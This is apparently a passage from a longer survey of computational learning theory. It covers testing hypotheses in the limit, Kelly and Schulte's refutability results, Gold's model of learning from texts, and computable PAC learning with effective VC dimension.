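Some claims, such as "exactly one raven is white", are neither verifiable nor refutable. If a tester has seen one white raven, a second could still turn up, and if the tester has seen none, a first could. The tester can still decide the claim in the limit by starting with "false", switching to "true" at the first white raven and back to "false" at the second.

*Limiting recursion* (Gold, 1965) and *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski* (Putnam, 1965), both published in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, studied the procedures of this kind that define the limit-computable sets. Putnam pointed out that someone who always accepts the latest answer will make only finitely many mistakes, since the procedure revises its answer only finitely often.

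Learning theorists call these revisions mind changes. Putnam proved that a fixed limit on their number can be set in advance exactly for the sets built from finitely many c.e. sets using "and", "or" and "not". Suppose a program's guesses about n begin with "no" and change at most three times. Then n is a member if the guesses change once or three times. For each i, the numbers whose guesses change at least i times form a c.e. set, because running the program eventually reveals those changes. The members are the numbers with at least one change but not at least two, together with those that have at least three.

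Conversely, if a set is built from k c.e. sets, a program can start by assuming that n is in none of them, then alternate among the k enumerators and correct its answer whenever n appears on another list, which takes at most k revisions.

A limit on revisions can also determine what a tester should output early on. An ornithologist who answers "all ravens are black" until a white one appears needs at most one revision. One who begins with "some raven is not black" must eventually revise that answer if only black ravens appear, and a white raven after that forces a second revision.

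For other questions, any reliable rule may require arbitrarily many revisions. Suppose an agent knows that either all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a rule that decides between these hypotheses in the limit. The agent keeps its current answer until more than 70% of the swans observed so far have the other colour. Under any reliable rule, a long enough run of white swans must lead the agent to answer "white", and a long enough run of black swans after that must lead it to answer "black". This can happen any number of times before all the remaining swans are one colour.

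Without background knowledge, a similar claim cannot be decided even in the limit. Kelly and Schulte's example amounts to the hypothesis that the lamp is off at only finitely many steps. An opponent who controls the lamp can turn it on after each verdict of "false" and off after any other output. If the tester settles on "false", the lamp stays on and the hypothesis is true. If the tester never settles on "false", the lamp is off infinitely often and the hypothesis is false. Either way the tester fails, however much it can compute. Yet the hypothesis's predictions are not hard to work out, since it entails nothing about any particular step.

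A tester can still achieve something weaker by outputting "true" whenever the lamp has just been on and "false" whenever it has just been off. Its verdicts then settle on "true" exactly when the hypothesis is true. Kelly and Schulte call this verification in the limit. A tester refutes a hypothesis in the limit if its verdicts settle on "false" exactly when the hypothesis is false.

### What a program can catch

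Under hypothesis B, the lamp has only one correct data stream, and any other stream differs from it at some step. An ideal observer who knew which programs halt would notice the difference as soon as it appeared. An ideal observer could refute in the same way any false hypothesis that fixes the lamp's state at each step, including the uncountably many that no string describes. The question is which of these hypotheses a program can refute.

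The lamp can depart from B by being off at a step whose program halts, or on at a step whose program never halts. In the earlier example, program 4 halted after a million steps, so if the lamp is off at step 4, a tester that runs all programs in turns will discover the mismatch in round 1,000,000. Program 1 never halts, so the lamp would also contradict B if it were on at step 1, but running program 1 will never reveal this. A tester might have a proof that program 1 runs forever, but no method can prove this for every program that never halts.

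The first of B's two parts is the weaker hypothesis that the lamp is on at step n whenever program n halts, with no claim about the other steps. A program can refute this hypothesis by the method just described. The hypothesis predicts "on" at step n exactly when program n halts, so its predictions are c.e. but not computable. A program can therefore refute some hypotheses with uncomputable predictions, even when the data are only "on" and "off".

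No program can refute the hypothesis that the lamp is on at step n *only* when program n halts. If one could, we could feed it a stream in which the lamp is on only at step n. It would output "false" exactly when program n never halts, so we could use it to list the programs that never halt, which no program can do.

This argument does not show whether B as a whole can be tested. Its stream also has the lamp off at many steps where B requires it to be on, so a tester for B could reject it for those errors. A more general argument shows that some wrong streams contain no error that a program can find.

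### Why a refutable on/off sequence is computable

Suppose that some program refutes the hypothesis that the lamp follows a particular sequence s. That program can be turned into a decider for s. To find the lamp's state at step n:

1. Write down every possible on/off record of some length m greater than n. There are 2ᵐ of them.
2. Run the tester on each record, one observation at a time, and cross out the record if the tester outputs "false" at any point.
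3. If all the remaining records have the same state at step n, output that state. Otherwise, increase m by one and start again.

The beginning of s is never crossed out, so any state that the procedure outputs is correct. The procedure also always stops. If it did not, then for every m some record with the wrong state at step n would survive. These records would form an infinite tree in which each record has at most two continuations, and by König's lemma such a tree contains an infinite path. This path would be a complete data stream that is wrong at step n and that the tester never rejects, which contradicts the assumption that the tester refutes the hypothesis.

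For example, suppose a slow tester for hypothesis A, under which the lamp is on only at even steps, checks step 0 after two observations and step 1 after four. The tester rejects four of the eight records of length three. The lamp is on at step 1 in two of the remaining records and off in the other two. The tester rejects twelve of the sixteen records of length four, and the lamp is off at step 1 in all four that remain. The procedure therefore outputs "off" for step 1, using only the tester's rejections.

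Since B has no decider, no program can refute it. The same is true of C, which reverses the states. Kelly and Schulte prove the stronger result that an on/off sequence must be computable if a program can verify it, even if only in the limit. So no program can decide B in the limit either. The halting set is limit-computable, so a program's guess about any one step eventually settles. But B makes a claim about infinitely many steps, and there may never be a time when all the guesses have settled.

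A tester program can, however, refute B in the limit. If it ever finds that the lamp was off at a step whose program halts, it outputs "false" from then on. Meanwhile, it goes through the steps where the lamp was on, in order, and waits for each step's program to halt. It outputs "false" while waiting and "true" once each time a program halts. If the lamp was on for a program that never halts, the tester waits forever and settles on "false". If B is true, every wait ends, so the tester outputs "true" infinitely often and never settles on "false".

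### A device that reports halting times

Now replace the lamp with a device that displays a number or a word. At step n it reports how many steps program n takes to halt, or "never" if it does not halt. With the programs from the earlier example, the correct reports begin 4, never, 2, 6, 1,000,000, never. No program can compute this sequence, since it would solve the halting problem. But a program can catch every false report:

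| Program | Correct report | False report | How a tester catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | never | 10 | runs program 1 for 10 steps, and it has not halted |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | runs program 3 for 9 steps, and it halts at step 6 |
| 4 | 1,000,000 | never | keeps running program 4 until it halts |

A tester that alternates among these checks for all reports refutes the hypothesis that the device is always correct if that hypothesis is false. It needs no oracle and never rejects a correct device. The time needed to catch a false "never" has no computable limit, but the tester eventually catches it.

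The difference from B lies in what the data contain. When the lamp is on at step n, it indicates that program n halts without saying when, so a tester has no point at which to stop and call the claim false. The device's number is a witness, meaning a piece of evidence that a program can check in finite time. "Never" comes with no witness, but it needs none, because if it is false the program itself will eventually halt. Uncomputable predictions therefore do not by themselves make a hypothesis untestable. What matters is whether the data carry witnesses for the claims that a program could not otherwise catch if they were false. (Whether an agent could come to believe that such a device really works is a further question.)

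Kelly and Schulte give a general condition that covers the device. A program can refute a hypothesis that fixes every observation if it can refute each false statement of the form "the observation at step n is x". If the sequence is uncomputable, no program can confirm every true statement of this form. Exactly one observation is correct at each step, so such a program could compute the sequence by waiting for a confirmation at each step.

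The method of crossing out records does not make the device's reports computable, because infinitely many reports are possible at each step. However long a tester runs program 1, it still has larger numbers to rule out. If the reports had a known computable limit at each step, the method would work, but the halting problem would then be solvable too, by running each program up to its limit.

The device could also send its reports through the lamp. For each program, the lamp stays on for as many steps as the program takes to halt, then turns off for one step. To report "never", the lamp is off for one step without turning on first. The sequence begins on, on, on, on, off for program 0, then off for program 1, then on, on, off for program 2. This sequence is uncomputable, so no program can refute it.

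The problem is streams like the one where the lamp reports correctly on program 0 and then stays on forever. This is wrong because program 1 never halts, but the lamp never completes a number that a tester could check. After a thousand "on" steps, the tester knows only that program 1 has not halted within a thousand steps, which is consistent with the lamp's output so far. If the agent may assume that every report eventually ends, it can exclude such streams, and a program can again refute the hypothesis. So the result about on/off sequences depends on requiring success on every possible stream.

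### Reports that check one another

Witnesses can also make far more complex sequences testable. Kelly and Schulte adapted a result of David Hilbert and Paul Bernays to construct a hypothesis that fixes every observation and that a program can refute, although no formula of arithmetic defines the sequence of observations. A simplified version uses a device that goes through all sentences of arithmetic written with their quantifiers at the front and reports whether each is true. When it reports that a "there is" sentence is true, it also gives the smallest number that makes the rest of the sentence true. When it reports that a "for all" sentence is false, it gives the smallest counterexample.

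A tester can check the reports as follows:

1. If a sentence has no quantifiers, such as "2 + 2 = 5", it calculates whether the sentence is true.
2. If the device reports that "there is a number k such that…" is true, with 7 as the number, the tester waits for the reports on the cases k = 0 to k = 7. The first seven should be "false" and the last "true".
3. If the device reports that such a sentence is false, the tester watches for any case that the device reports as true.
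4. It treats "for all" sentences in the same way, with "true" and "false" exchanged.

If the device reports wrongly on any sentences, we can choose one of them with the fewest quantifiers. If it has no quantifiers, the tester can find the error by calculation. Otherwise, its individual cases have one quantifier fewer, so the device reports on them correctly, and these reports will eventually conflict with the wrong one. The tester therefore catches every incorrect device, even though truth in arithmetic lies above every level of the arithmetical hierarchy.

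In this example, the tester may need later observations to find out that earlier ones already contradicted the hypothesis. Kelly and Schulte suggest that this blurs the distinction between formal and empirical inquiry, since the tester uses future data to settle a logical question about past data. They acknowledge that they designed the example for this purpose, and leave open whether any hypothesis of real scientific interest behaves the same way.

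Their main theorem covers all the standards of testing. It concerns working out, from a hypothesis and the data so far, whether the hypothesis entails a given observation at a given step. The table shows how hard this can be when a program can test the hypothesis. "On/off" means any finite range of observations, and "numbers" means an infinite one. "No limit" means that the predictions may lie beyond every level of the arithmetical hierarchy.

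| A program can… | One on/off sequence | One sequence of numbers | Any hypothesis about on/off data | Any hypothesis about numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| decide it | impossible | impossible | computable | co-c.e. |
| verify it | impossible | impossible | co-c.e. | co-c.e. |
| refute it | computable | no limit | c.e. | no limit |
| decide it in the limit | computable | no limit | Π₂ | no limit |
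| verify it in the limit | computable | no limit | Π₂ | no limit |
| refute it in the limit | no limit | no limit | no limit | no limit |

The "impossible" entries follow from an old sceptical argument that Kelly and Schulte attribute to Sextus Empiricus. If a tester declared that the lamp follows one particular endless sequence, the lamp could still depart from it at the next step.

Even a hypothesis that a program can decide may have predictions that no program can compute. Suppose the device first displays a number n, and the hypothesis is that at step n + 1 it will display either "never" or a number of steps within which program n halts. A tester can decide this by waiting for that report and, if it is a number, running program n for that many steps. But an agent who has seen only n can't tell whether the hypothesis requires the report "never" without knowing whether program n ever halts,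 and no program can determine that for every n.

### Why the tester must be slow to reject

If a hypothesis predicts an uncomputable sequence, a program that tests it cannot always reject a wrong observation at once. Suppose a tester for the halting-time device could. To find the correct report for program 0, we give the tester "never". If the tester rejects it, program 0 halts, and we can run the program to find out when. Otherwise, "never" is correct. We can then use that report to do the same for program 1, and so on. This would compute the whole sequence, which is impossible.

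Kelly and Schulte use this delay to criticise Bayesian methods, in which an agent assigns probabilities to hypotheses and revises them by conditioning on the data. Such an agent must give a hypothesis probability zero as soon as the data contradict it. The agent succeeds if its probability for the hypothesis approaches one when the hypothesis is true and zero when it is false. For their arithmetic example, Kelly and Schulte prove that no Bayesian agent whose probabilities are definable in arithmetic can succeed on every data stream. An ordinary program can, by outputting one until it finds an error and zero afterwards.

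Kelly and Schulte record a Bayesian reply in a note. Any Bayesian agent will succeed on a set of streams to which its initial probabilities assign probability one, so it was certain, in this sense, not to encounter the streams on which it fails. They leave the reader to judge whether requiring success on every stream is too strict or requiring success with probability one is too lenient, but they point out that in this case a program can succeed on every stream.

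## Learning which hypothesis is true

A learner must produce a description of the true hypothesis from data alone, whereas a tester judges a hypothesis that somebody has already proposed. No learner can do this for every possible hypothesis, so learning theorists ask which classes of hypotheses a single learner can learn. They use two main standards of success. Learning in the limit requires the learner to eventually settle on exactly the right hypothesis. Learning from random samples requires only that the learner probably finds a nearly correct hypothesis, but it must do so after a number of observations fixed in advance.

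### Gold's model

Mark Gold introduced the standard model of learning in the limit in 1967. The target is a c.e. set of numbers, which might be codes for the grammatical sentences of a language, or the steps at which the lamp is on. The learner receives a text, which is a sequence that lists every member of the set and nothing else, one at a time, in any order and with any repetitions. After each example, the learner outputs a description. It learns the set if, on every text for that set, its descriptions eventually stop changing and the last one is correct.

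Berger and colleagues illustrate the model with the multiples of 4 and the multiples of 2. Suppose a text begins 8, 20, 4, 8, 6. The learner outputs a program for the multiples of 4 after each of the first four examples, and switches to the multiples of 2 when it receives 6. If the target is the multiples of 4, the learner is right from the start. If the target is the multiples of 2, a number that is not a multiple of 4 must eventually appear, and the learner then makes its only correction. A learner that began with the multiples of 2 would have no reason to correct itself on a text for the multiples of 4, because every example would fit its guess. A text never shows that a number is not in the set, so it cannot show that a guess is too large.

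Any single set is trivially learnable, by a program that ignores the data and always outputs a description of that set. The interesting question is whether one learner can learn every set in a class. All the finite sets together are learnable, since the learner can simply output the set of examples it has received so far. But if we add just one infinite set to this class, such as the set of all numbers, no learner can learn it. Suppose that one could. We can then construct a text as follows:

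1. Present 0 again and again. This is a text for the finite set {0}, so the learner must at some point output a description of {0}.
2. Then present 1 again and again, until the learner outputs a description of {0, 1}.
3. Do the same with 2, then 3, and so on.

Every number appears in the result, so it is a text for the set of all numbers. But the learner outputs descriptions of {0}, {0, 1}, {0, 1, 2} and so on, so it never settles. This contradicts the assumption that it learns the set of all numbers.

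The argument doesn't assume that the learner is a program, so even an agent with a halting oracle would fail. The learner fails because it doesn't see the lamp's complete on/off record. If it did, it could learn any class for which a program lists deciders. It would output the first decider on the list that agrees with the record so far. The record eventually rules out each wrong decider before the first correct one, and it never rules out the correct one.

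### Deciders early, late or never

Gold's model does not specify whether the learner must output enumerators or deciders. Berger and colleagues compared four requirements. Each requirement in the table lets a program learn strictly more classes than the one above it, even if we count only classes in which every set is computable.

| Requirement | What the learner must output |
|---|---|
| Always deciders | a decider after any data whatever, including data from no set in the class |
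| Deciders on relevant data | a decider whenever the data come from a set in the class |
| A decider in the end | anything at first, but it must settle on a correct decider |
| An enumerator in the end | anything at first, but it must settle on a correct enumerator |

A learner that always outputs deciders is the most restricted, because all its possible hypotheses belong to one uniformly computable family. Running the learner on every finite list of examples produces a list of deciders for that family. In a companion paper, Berger, Böther and colleagues (2020) show that, conversely, if a learner chooses its hypotheses from a uniformly computable family, some learner that always outputs deciders can learn the same sets.

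Such a learner does have one practical advantage, because it can check whether its current hypothesis includes all the examples so far and change the hypothesis if it does not. A learner with only an enumerator might wait forever for an example to appear on the list. As the companion paper explains, this is why theorists can assume that learners of uniformly computable families always agree with their data, but cannot assume this of learners in general.

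### Sets that contain their own descriptions

Berger and colleagues show that one requirement is stricter than another by using sets whose members contain a description of the whole set. Any pair of numbers (e, y) can be coded as a single number. The class contains every non-empty set whose members are all pairs with the same first number e, where program e is a decider for the set. A learner can learn this class by outputting the e from any example. The output is a decider whenever the data come from a set in the class, but it may not be on other data, because an arbitrary pair can begin with the number of a program that never halts.

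No learner that always outputs deciders can learn this class. Let M be any learner of that kind. We construct a set L in stages, starting with stage 0, while also presenting its members to M. At stage x:

1. Run M on the examples presented so far. It outputs a decider d.
2. Run d to find out whether it includes the pair (e, 2x).
3. If d answers "no", put (e, 2x) into L. If d answers "yes", leave that pair out and put (e, 2x + 1) into L instead. Either way, present the new member to M.

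Here e is the number of a program that decides L by carrying out this construction. Such a program exists because Kleene's recursion theorem lets a program use its own number. The program always gives an answer, because it can decide whether L contains (e, 2x) or (e, 2x + 1) by carrying out the construction up to stage x. So L belongs to the class. But M's hypothesis at every stage x is wrong about (e, 2x), so M never outputs a correct description on this text.

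The construction relies on M outputting only total programs. If M could output a partial program, step 2 might never finish, and then e would not be a decider.

A similar construction shows that learners can learn more classes by outputting enumerators than by outputting deciders, even when every target is computable. The class contains the computable sets whose members all begin with the same number e, where program e is an *enumerator* of the set. A learner can again read e from any example. Suppose that M only has to settle on a decider eventually. The construction presents the first member (e, 0) repeatedly and runs each program that M outputs to see whether it includes (e, 1). If one outputs "no", the construction adds (e, 1) to the set. If one outputs "yes", it skips (e, 1) and adds (e, 2). It then repeats this with the newest member and the pair after it.

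If an answer always comes, the set is infinite, and M cannot have settled on a correct description, because each answer from its final program would be wrong. If at some point an answer never comes, the set is finite, and M cannot have settled on a decider, because a decider would have answered. Program e lists the set in both cases but cannot detect which case holds. The set is computable either way, since it is either finite or listed in increasing order, but M has no general way to find a decider for it from the examples.

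The remaining gap is between learners that must output deciders on all data from sets in the class and learners that only have to end with one. Berger and colleagues add many finite sets to the class, chosen so that their early examples could also come from an infinite set. A learner that must output deciders on data from all these finite sets must therefore also output them throughout the text for the infinite set, and a construction like the one for L makes each of these deciders wrong.

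### Clocks and memory

A learner may also fail because it has too little information about its own progress. Another class from Berger and colleagues contains one set for each program e. If program e never halts, the set contains all the pairs (e, 0), (e, 1), (e, 2) and so on. If program e halts with output m, the set contains only the pairs up to (e, m).

No program can determine from e which of these sets is the target, but a learner that counts its examples can still learn the class. After t examples, it runs program e for t steps. If e has not halted, the learner outputs a decider for the infinite set. If e has halted, it outputs a decider for the finite one. This check makes the learner change its hypothesis at most once.

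A learner that receives only the set of examples so far, without their number or order, cannot learn this class. Once it has received every member of a finite set, its input stops changing, so its output does too. Suppose program e searches for a number m such that the learner, given exactly the pairs (e, 0) to (e, m), outputs a description of a set that also contains (e, m + 1). If the search succeeds, program e halts with output m. The target then ends at (e, m), but the learner's final hypothesis also contains (e, m + 1). If the search never succeeds, the target contains every pair (e, n), but when the pairs arrive in order, the learner's hypothesis never includes the next one.

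Other learners remember only their current hypothesis and the latest example. They cannot learn the class that contains the set of all positive numbers and every finite set that includes 0. A learner with full memory can learn this class by outputting the set of positive numbers until 0 appears, and from then on the set of examples received.

The proof for a forgetful learner uses what Lenore and Manuel Blum called a locking sequence in 1975. If a learner learns a set, there is a finite sequence of examples from it after which no further examples from that set change the learner's hypothesis. Otherwise, one could keep inserting examples that do change it, and the learner would never settle. Suppose x is the largest number in a locking sequence for the positive numbers. The text can continue with x + 1 and then 0 forever, or with x + 2 and then 0 forever. Neither x + 1 nor x + 2 changes the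 hypothesis, so the learner can't remember which one it received and gives the same outputs on both texts, although they describe different sets.

### Settling on one description or one meaning

Gold's standard requires the learner to settle on a single program. A weaker standard, which learning theorists call behaviourally correct learning, requires only that every program be correct from some point on, so the learner may keep switching among correct programs for the same set. The learner has no general way to avoid this switching, because no program can confirm in every case that two deciders agree.

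Berger and colleagues show that learners can handle more classes under the weaker standard. Their example is a learner that outputs the largest number it has received and treats it as a program. Given an infinite set whose members are all deciders for that set, it outputs larger and larger numbers forever, and all of them are correct. Now let M be a learner that must settle on one program. We again construct the text in stages:

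1. Choose two new program numbers, p and q, larger than any example so far.
2. Try continuing the text with p repeated and, separately, with q repeated, until M changes its hypothesis in one of these trials.
3. Keep the continuation that caused the change, exclude the other number from the set permanently, and go to the next stage.

If every stage ends, M fails because it changes its hypothesis infinitely often on a text for a single set. If some stage never ends, M fails because it gives the same final hypothesis for two different finite sets, one containing p and the other q. With the recursion theorem, one can write the programs so that the largest-number learner succeeds in both cases.

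Berger and colleagues prove that the weaker standard also lets a learner that remembers only its last hypothesis learn every class that a learner with full memory can. The learner stores the whole record of examples inside its hypothesis, as padding that doesn't affect what the program computes. At each step it recovers the record, adds the new example and outputs a new program with more padding. This method fails under Gold's standard because the program never stops changing.

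### Learning from random samples

Learning in the limit puts no bound on how long success will take. Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, bounds the number of observations needed by accepting small errors. Each observation consists of a step and the lamp's state at that step. An unknown probability distribution generates the observations independently, and the error of a hypothesis is the probability that it is wrong about a new observation.

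A learner PAC learns a class if, for every margin ε and failure probability δ, there is a sample size that works for every distribution. Given a sample of that size, the learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a hypothesis whose error is at most ε above that of the best hypothesis in the class. This version is called agnostic because the true hypothesis need not belong to the class. The realizable version assumes that some hypothesis in the class fits the data perfectly, or that hypotheses in the class come arbitrarily close. A proper learner outputs only hypotheses from the class, while an improper one may output others.

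Whether a class is PAC learnable depends on how many on/off patterns it contains. A class shatters a set of steps if every possible pattern on those steps comes from some hypothesis in the class. The class's VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set it shatters. For example, the class of lamps that are on during a single interval and off at all other times has VC dimension 2, because these lamps can produce all four patterns on some pair of steps but can't produce the pattern on, off, on for any three steps.

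Empirical risk minimisation, or ERM, picks from the class a hypothesis that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample. Blumer and colleagues proved in 1989 that a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and that ERM then learns it.

Neither standard of learning implies the other. The class of all finite sets has infinite VC dimension, so it is not PAC learnable, but a very simple program learns it in Gold's model. The class containing the set of all numbers and the sets {0}, {0, 1}, {0, 1, 2} and so on is PAC learnable, but no learner can learn it from texts, because the earlier proof used only these sets. Its VC dimension is 1, since every set in it that contains a number also contains all smaller ones, and ERM is easy to carry out.

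### When the learner must be a program

The theorem about VC dimension counts any function from samples to hypotheses as a learner, even if no program can compute it. In 2020, Agarwal and colleagues proposed computable PAC learning, in which the learner must be a total program that outputs deciders. They were motivated partly by a 2019 result by Shai Ben-David and colleagues, who found a learning problem for which the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute that a learner exists. Ben-David and colleagues attributed this to counting arbitrary functions as learners.

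Agarwal and colleagues also classified how a program can represent a class. *On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning* (Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner, 2024) states the definitions. A class is decidably representable if some computable set of programs computes exactly its hypotheses, and recursively enumerably representable if some c.e. set of programs does. If any programs are allowed, the two conditions are equivalent by Craig's padding trick. They differ when a fixed notation gives each hypothesis a single code. For example, the code for a lamp that is on at only finitely many steps can be the list of those steps. *On Computable Online Learning* (Hasrati and Ben-David, 2023) defines decidable representation in this stricter way.

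The class of computable hypotheses Hₙ, built from the halting problem, has neither kind of representation. Under Hₙ, the lamp is on at step 2n, on at step 2n + 1 if program n halts, and off at all other steps. The VC dimension of this class is 1, because the lamp is never on at the same step under two different hypotheses, and under no hypothesis is it on at step 2n + 1 but off at step 2n. The class is therefore PAC learnable, but no program can be a proper learner for it, even in the realizable case.

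To see why, suppose that such a learner exists, and let m be the sample size it needs for ε = δ = ½. To find out whether program n halts, we give the learner m copies of the observation "the lamp is on at step 2n". A distribution that always produces this observation would give the learner the same sample, so it must output a hypothesis under which the lamp is on at step 2n. The only such hypothesis in the class is Hₙ. The learner has therefore output a decider for Hₙ, and we can run it on step 2n + 1 to learn whether program n halts.

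An improper learner can avoid this problem by using the larger class of all lamps that are on at no more than two steps. ERM over this class only involves checking finitely many combinations of the steps in the sample, and the learner never needs to know whether program n halts. If the sample includes step 2n + 1, the learner sees the lamp's state there. If a reasonably large sample leaves that step out, the step is probably rare, so a mistake about it would add little error. Sterkenburg describes this as blotting out the uncomputable information in a class by adding more hypotheses.

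### Data that no hypothesis fits

If a class has finite VC dimension, a list of deciders for it is enough for realizable learning, because a program can go through the list until it finds a hypothesis that fits the whole sample. Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner (2025) prove a more general version that allows more than two labels in *On the Computability of Multiclass PAC Learning*. In the agnostic case, the search never ends if no hypothesis on the list fits the whole sample. The program also can't stop at a hypothesis with few mistakes, since a later one might make fewer.

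This difficulty does arise for another class by Agarwal and colleagues. *Computable learning of natural hypothesis classes* (Akbari and Harrison-Trainor, 2024) presents the class as having a lamp for each pair of numbers i and j such that the ith proof proves the jth formula of arithmetic. This lamp is on only at steps 2i and 2j + 1. A program can check proofs, so the class is decidably represented.

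But suppose that a proper agnostic learner receives only the observation "the lamp is on at step 2j + 1". If formula j has a proof, the learner must output a lamp that is on at that step. If it has no proof, no lamp in the class is on at that step. If such a learner were a program, it could therefore be used to decide which formulas are provable, which no program can do. In the realizable case, the learner could assume that a proof exists and search for it.

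As with the class of Hₙ, an improper learner can use all lamps that are on at no more than two steps. Agarwal and colleagues asked whether a program can always learn a decidably represented class of finite VC dimension if it may output hypotheses from outside the class. Sterkenburg proved in 2022 that it cannot always do so, using a class they had suggested.

This class consists of approximations to hypothesis B. For each number s, it contains the lamp that is on at step n exactly when program n has halted within s steps. By convention, only programs numbered below s count, so each lamp is on at only finitely many steps. Increasing s can only add steps at which the lamp is on. So for any two steps, the class cannot contain both a lamp that is on at the first but not the second and a lamp that is on at the second but not the first. The VC dimension is therefore 1.

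Sterkenburg's proof has two parts. The first shows that a computable learner for the class would provide a program that finds missing patterns:

1. Suppose that the learner needs m observations to come within ⅛ of the best error with probability greater than 6/7.
2. Choose any 2m steps. A sample of m observations covers at most half of them, so the learner has to guess the rest. By a standard result called the no-free-lunch theorem, there is an on/off pattern on these steps for which the learner's error is at least ⅛ with probability at least 1/7.
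3. A program can find such a pattern by running the learner on all possible samples from all possible patterns.
4. No lamp in the class produces this pattern, since the learner would have succeeded if one did.

The second part uses the recursion theorem to write 2m programs, each with access to all of their numbers. Each program takes these numbers as steps and computes the missing pattern for them. It halts if the pattern is "on" at its own number and runs forever if the pattern is "off". Once all the programs that will halt have done so, the corresponding lamp in the class produces the pattern that was supposed to be missing. So no computable learner exists, proper or improper.

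In step 3, the program has to run the learner on samples that no lamp in the class fits, so the proof needs a learner that always gives an answer. In the realizable case, a learner can succeed even if the lamp follows hypothesis B itself, which is uncomputable. Any finite sample then agrees with one of the approximations, because every halting program that the sample involves has halted by some stage. A program can search for such an approximation and output it. Since the VC dimension is 1, a sample size fixed in advance guarantees that the output is probably accurate, although there is no computable limit on how long the search will take.

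A program can therefore learn to correctly predict most observations of an uncomputable lamp. This is consistent with the result that no program can refute B, because any probability distribution puts nearly all its weight on some finite set of steps. A decider can be right about all of those steps and still be wrong about infinitely many others.

### What computable learning requires

Sterkenburg's argument suggested a general condition. If a class has VC dimension k, every set of k + 1 steps has some pattern that no hypothesis in the class produces. Delle Rose, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2023), in *Find a witness or shatter*, define the effective VC dimension as the smallest k for which a program can find such a pattern for any k + 1 steps. For the class of Hₙ, a program can always choose the pattern in which the lamp is on at all three steps, since no lamp is on at three different steps.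 For the approximations to B, finding a pattern would require information that no program can compute about which programs halt, and in what order.

Delle Rose and colleagues prove that a class has a computable learner, possibly improper, exactly when its effective VC dimension is finite. Sterkenburg had already shown that a computable learner yields a program for finding missing patterns. For the converse, Delle Rose and colleagues use such a program to enlarge the class, adding every lamp that is on at only finitely many steps and avoids the missing patterns on the steps before its last "on" step. The larger class still has finite VC dimension. A program can carry out ERM on it by checking the finitely many added lamps that are never on after the largest step in the sample. The construction also confirms a conjecture by Agarwal and colleagues that every class with an improper computable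 learner is contained in a class with a proper one.

For proper learners, Sterkenburg introduced a stronger condition, which also requires a program that computes a sufficient sample size from ε and δ. He proved that a class satisfies this exactly when its VC dimension is finite and a program can carry out ERM on it. If ERM is computable, the standard theory supplies the sample size. For the other direction, suppose we have a proper learner and a program for the sample size, and want to carry out ERM on a sample of n observations:

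1. Treat the sample as a distribution in which each of the n observations has probability 1/n.
2. Compute the sample size m that the learner needs for a margin smaller than 1/n.
3. Run the learner on every possible list of m observations from this distribution, and choose the output that makes the fewest mistakes on the original sample.

The learner's guarantee means that at least one of these lists leads to a hypothesis whose error on the sample is less than 1/n above the lowest possible. Errors on the sample are multiples of 1/n, so this hypothesis must have the lowest possible error.

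Sterkenburg left open whether a class can have a proper computable learner but no computable sample size. Delle Rose and colleagues found such a class. They divide the even steps into blocks, with k steps in block k. For each block, the class contains the lamps that are on at all but one of the block's steps. If program k halts, the class also contains a lamp that is on at every step of block k and at one odd step, which gives k's position on the list of halting programs. A program can check that position, so the class is decidably represented.

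Suppose a sample contains every step of block k once, and the lamp is on at all of them. Some lamp in the class fits this sample perfectly if and only if program k halts, so no program can carry out ERM. But a learner can output a lamp that is wrong at only one step of the block. If it chooses the step that occurs least often, it is wrong about at most 1/k of the sample, which is a small error when k is large. For smaller k, the learner goes further along the list of halting programs as the sample grows, so it eventually finds every halting program below any given number. Its error therefore approaches the minimum, but no program can compute how large the sample must be for the error to be close to the minimum.

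A class can also have a proper computable learner even though no program can list its hypotheses. Sterkenburg's example, slightly adapted, contains every lamp that is on during a single finite interval and, for each program a that never halts, the lamp that turns on after step a and stays on forever. In a notation that says when each lamp turns on and off, no program can list the codes for this class, because such a program could be used to list the programs that never halt. But on any finite sample, a lamp that stays on forever looks the same as one that turns off after the last step in the sample. ERM on the finite intervals is therefore also ERM on the whole class.

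(With a free choice of deciders, a program could list this class after all, by using for each a the decider that keeps the lamp on until program a halts. Replacing "program a never halts" with "program a is total" rules this out too, because being total is a Π₂ property and such a list would make it Σ₂.)

The table compares these classes in the agnostic case.

| Class | VC dimension | Can a program list it? | Proper computable learner? | Any computable learner? |
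|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite intervals | 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| Intervals plus lamps that stay on after step a, for total programs a | 2 | no | yes | yes |
| Blocks with halting programs | at most 3 | yes | yes, with no computable sample size | yes |
| Proofs and formulas | at most 2 | yes | no | yes |
| The hypotheses Hₙ | 1 | no | no | yes |
| Approximations to B | 1 | yes | no | no |

### Other settings

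In online learning, an opponent repeatedly chooses a step, the learner predicts the lamp's state at that step, and the opponent then reveals the correct answer. The Littlestone dimension of a class is the smallest limit on mistakes that an ideal learner can guarantee if some hypothesis in the class fits all the answers. Hasrati and Ben-David constructed a class for which this limit is finite but no program can guarantee it. They also asked whether every decidably represented class with a finite Littlestone dimension, a stronger condition than a finite VC dimension, has a computable PAC learner.

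Delle Rose and colleagues showed that even a Littlestone dimension of 1 does not guarantee that a program can PAC learn a class. For every program and every k, they reserve a block of k steps. If the program outputs a pattern for this block, the class contains a lamp that produces that pattern, with one extra "on" step that records how long the program ran. So no program can reliably find missing patterns. Yet no two of these lamps are on at the same step, so an ideal learner can predict "off" until its first mistake and then identify the lamp. A program could do the same by searching for the lamp, as long as the data come from a lamp in the class. It fails as a PAC learner because it must also handle data for which this search never ends.

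Gourdeau and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to more than two labels. They show that if the number of labels is finite, a computable version of a known dimension again determines which classes are learnable. In a 2024 paper, they also studied learning when an opponent may slightly alter the inputs before the learner's hypothesis classifies them. They constructed classes that have a computable learner for ordinary data and an ideal learner for altered data, but no computable learner for altered data.

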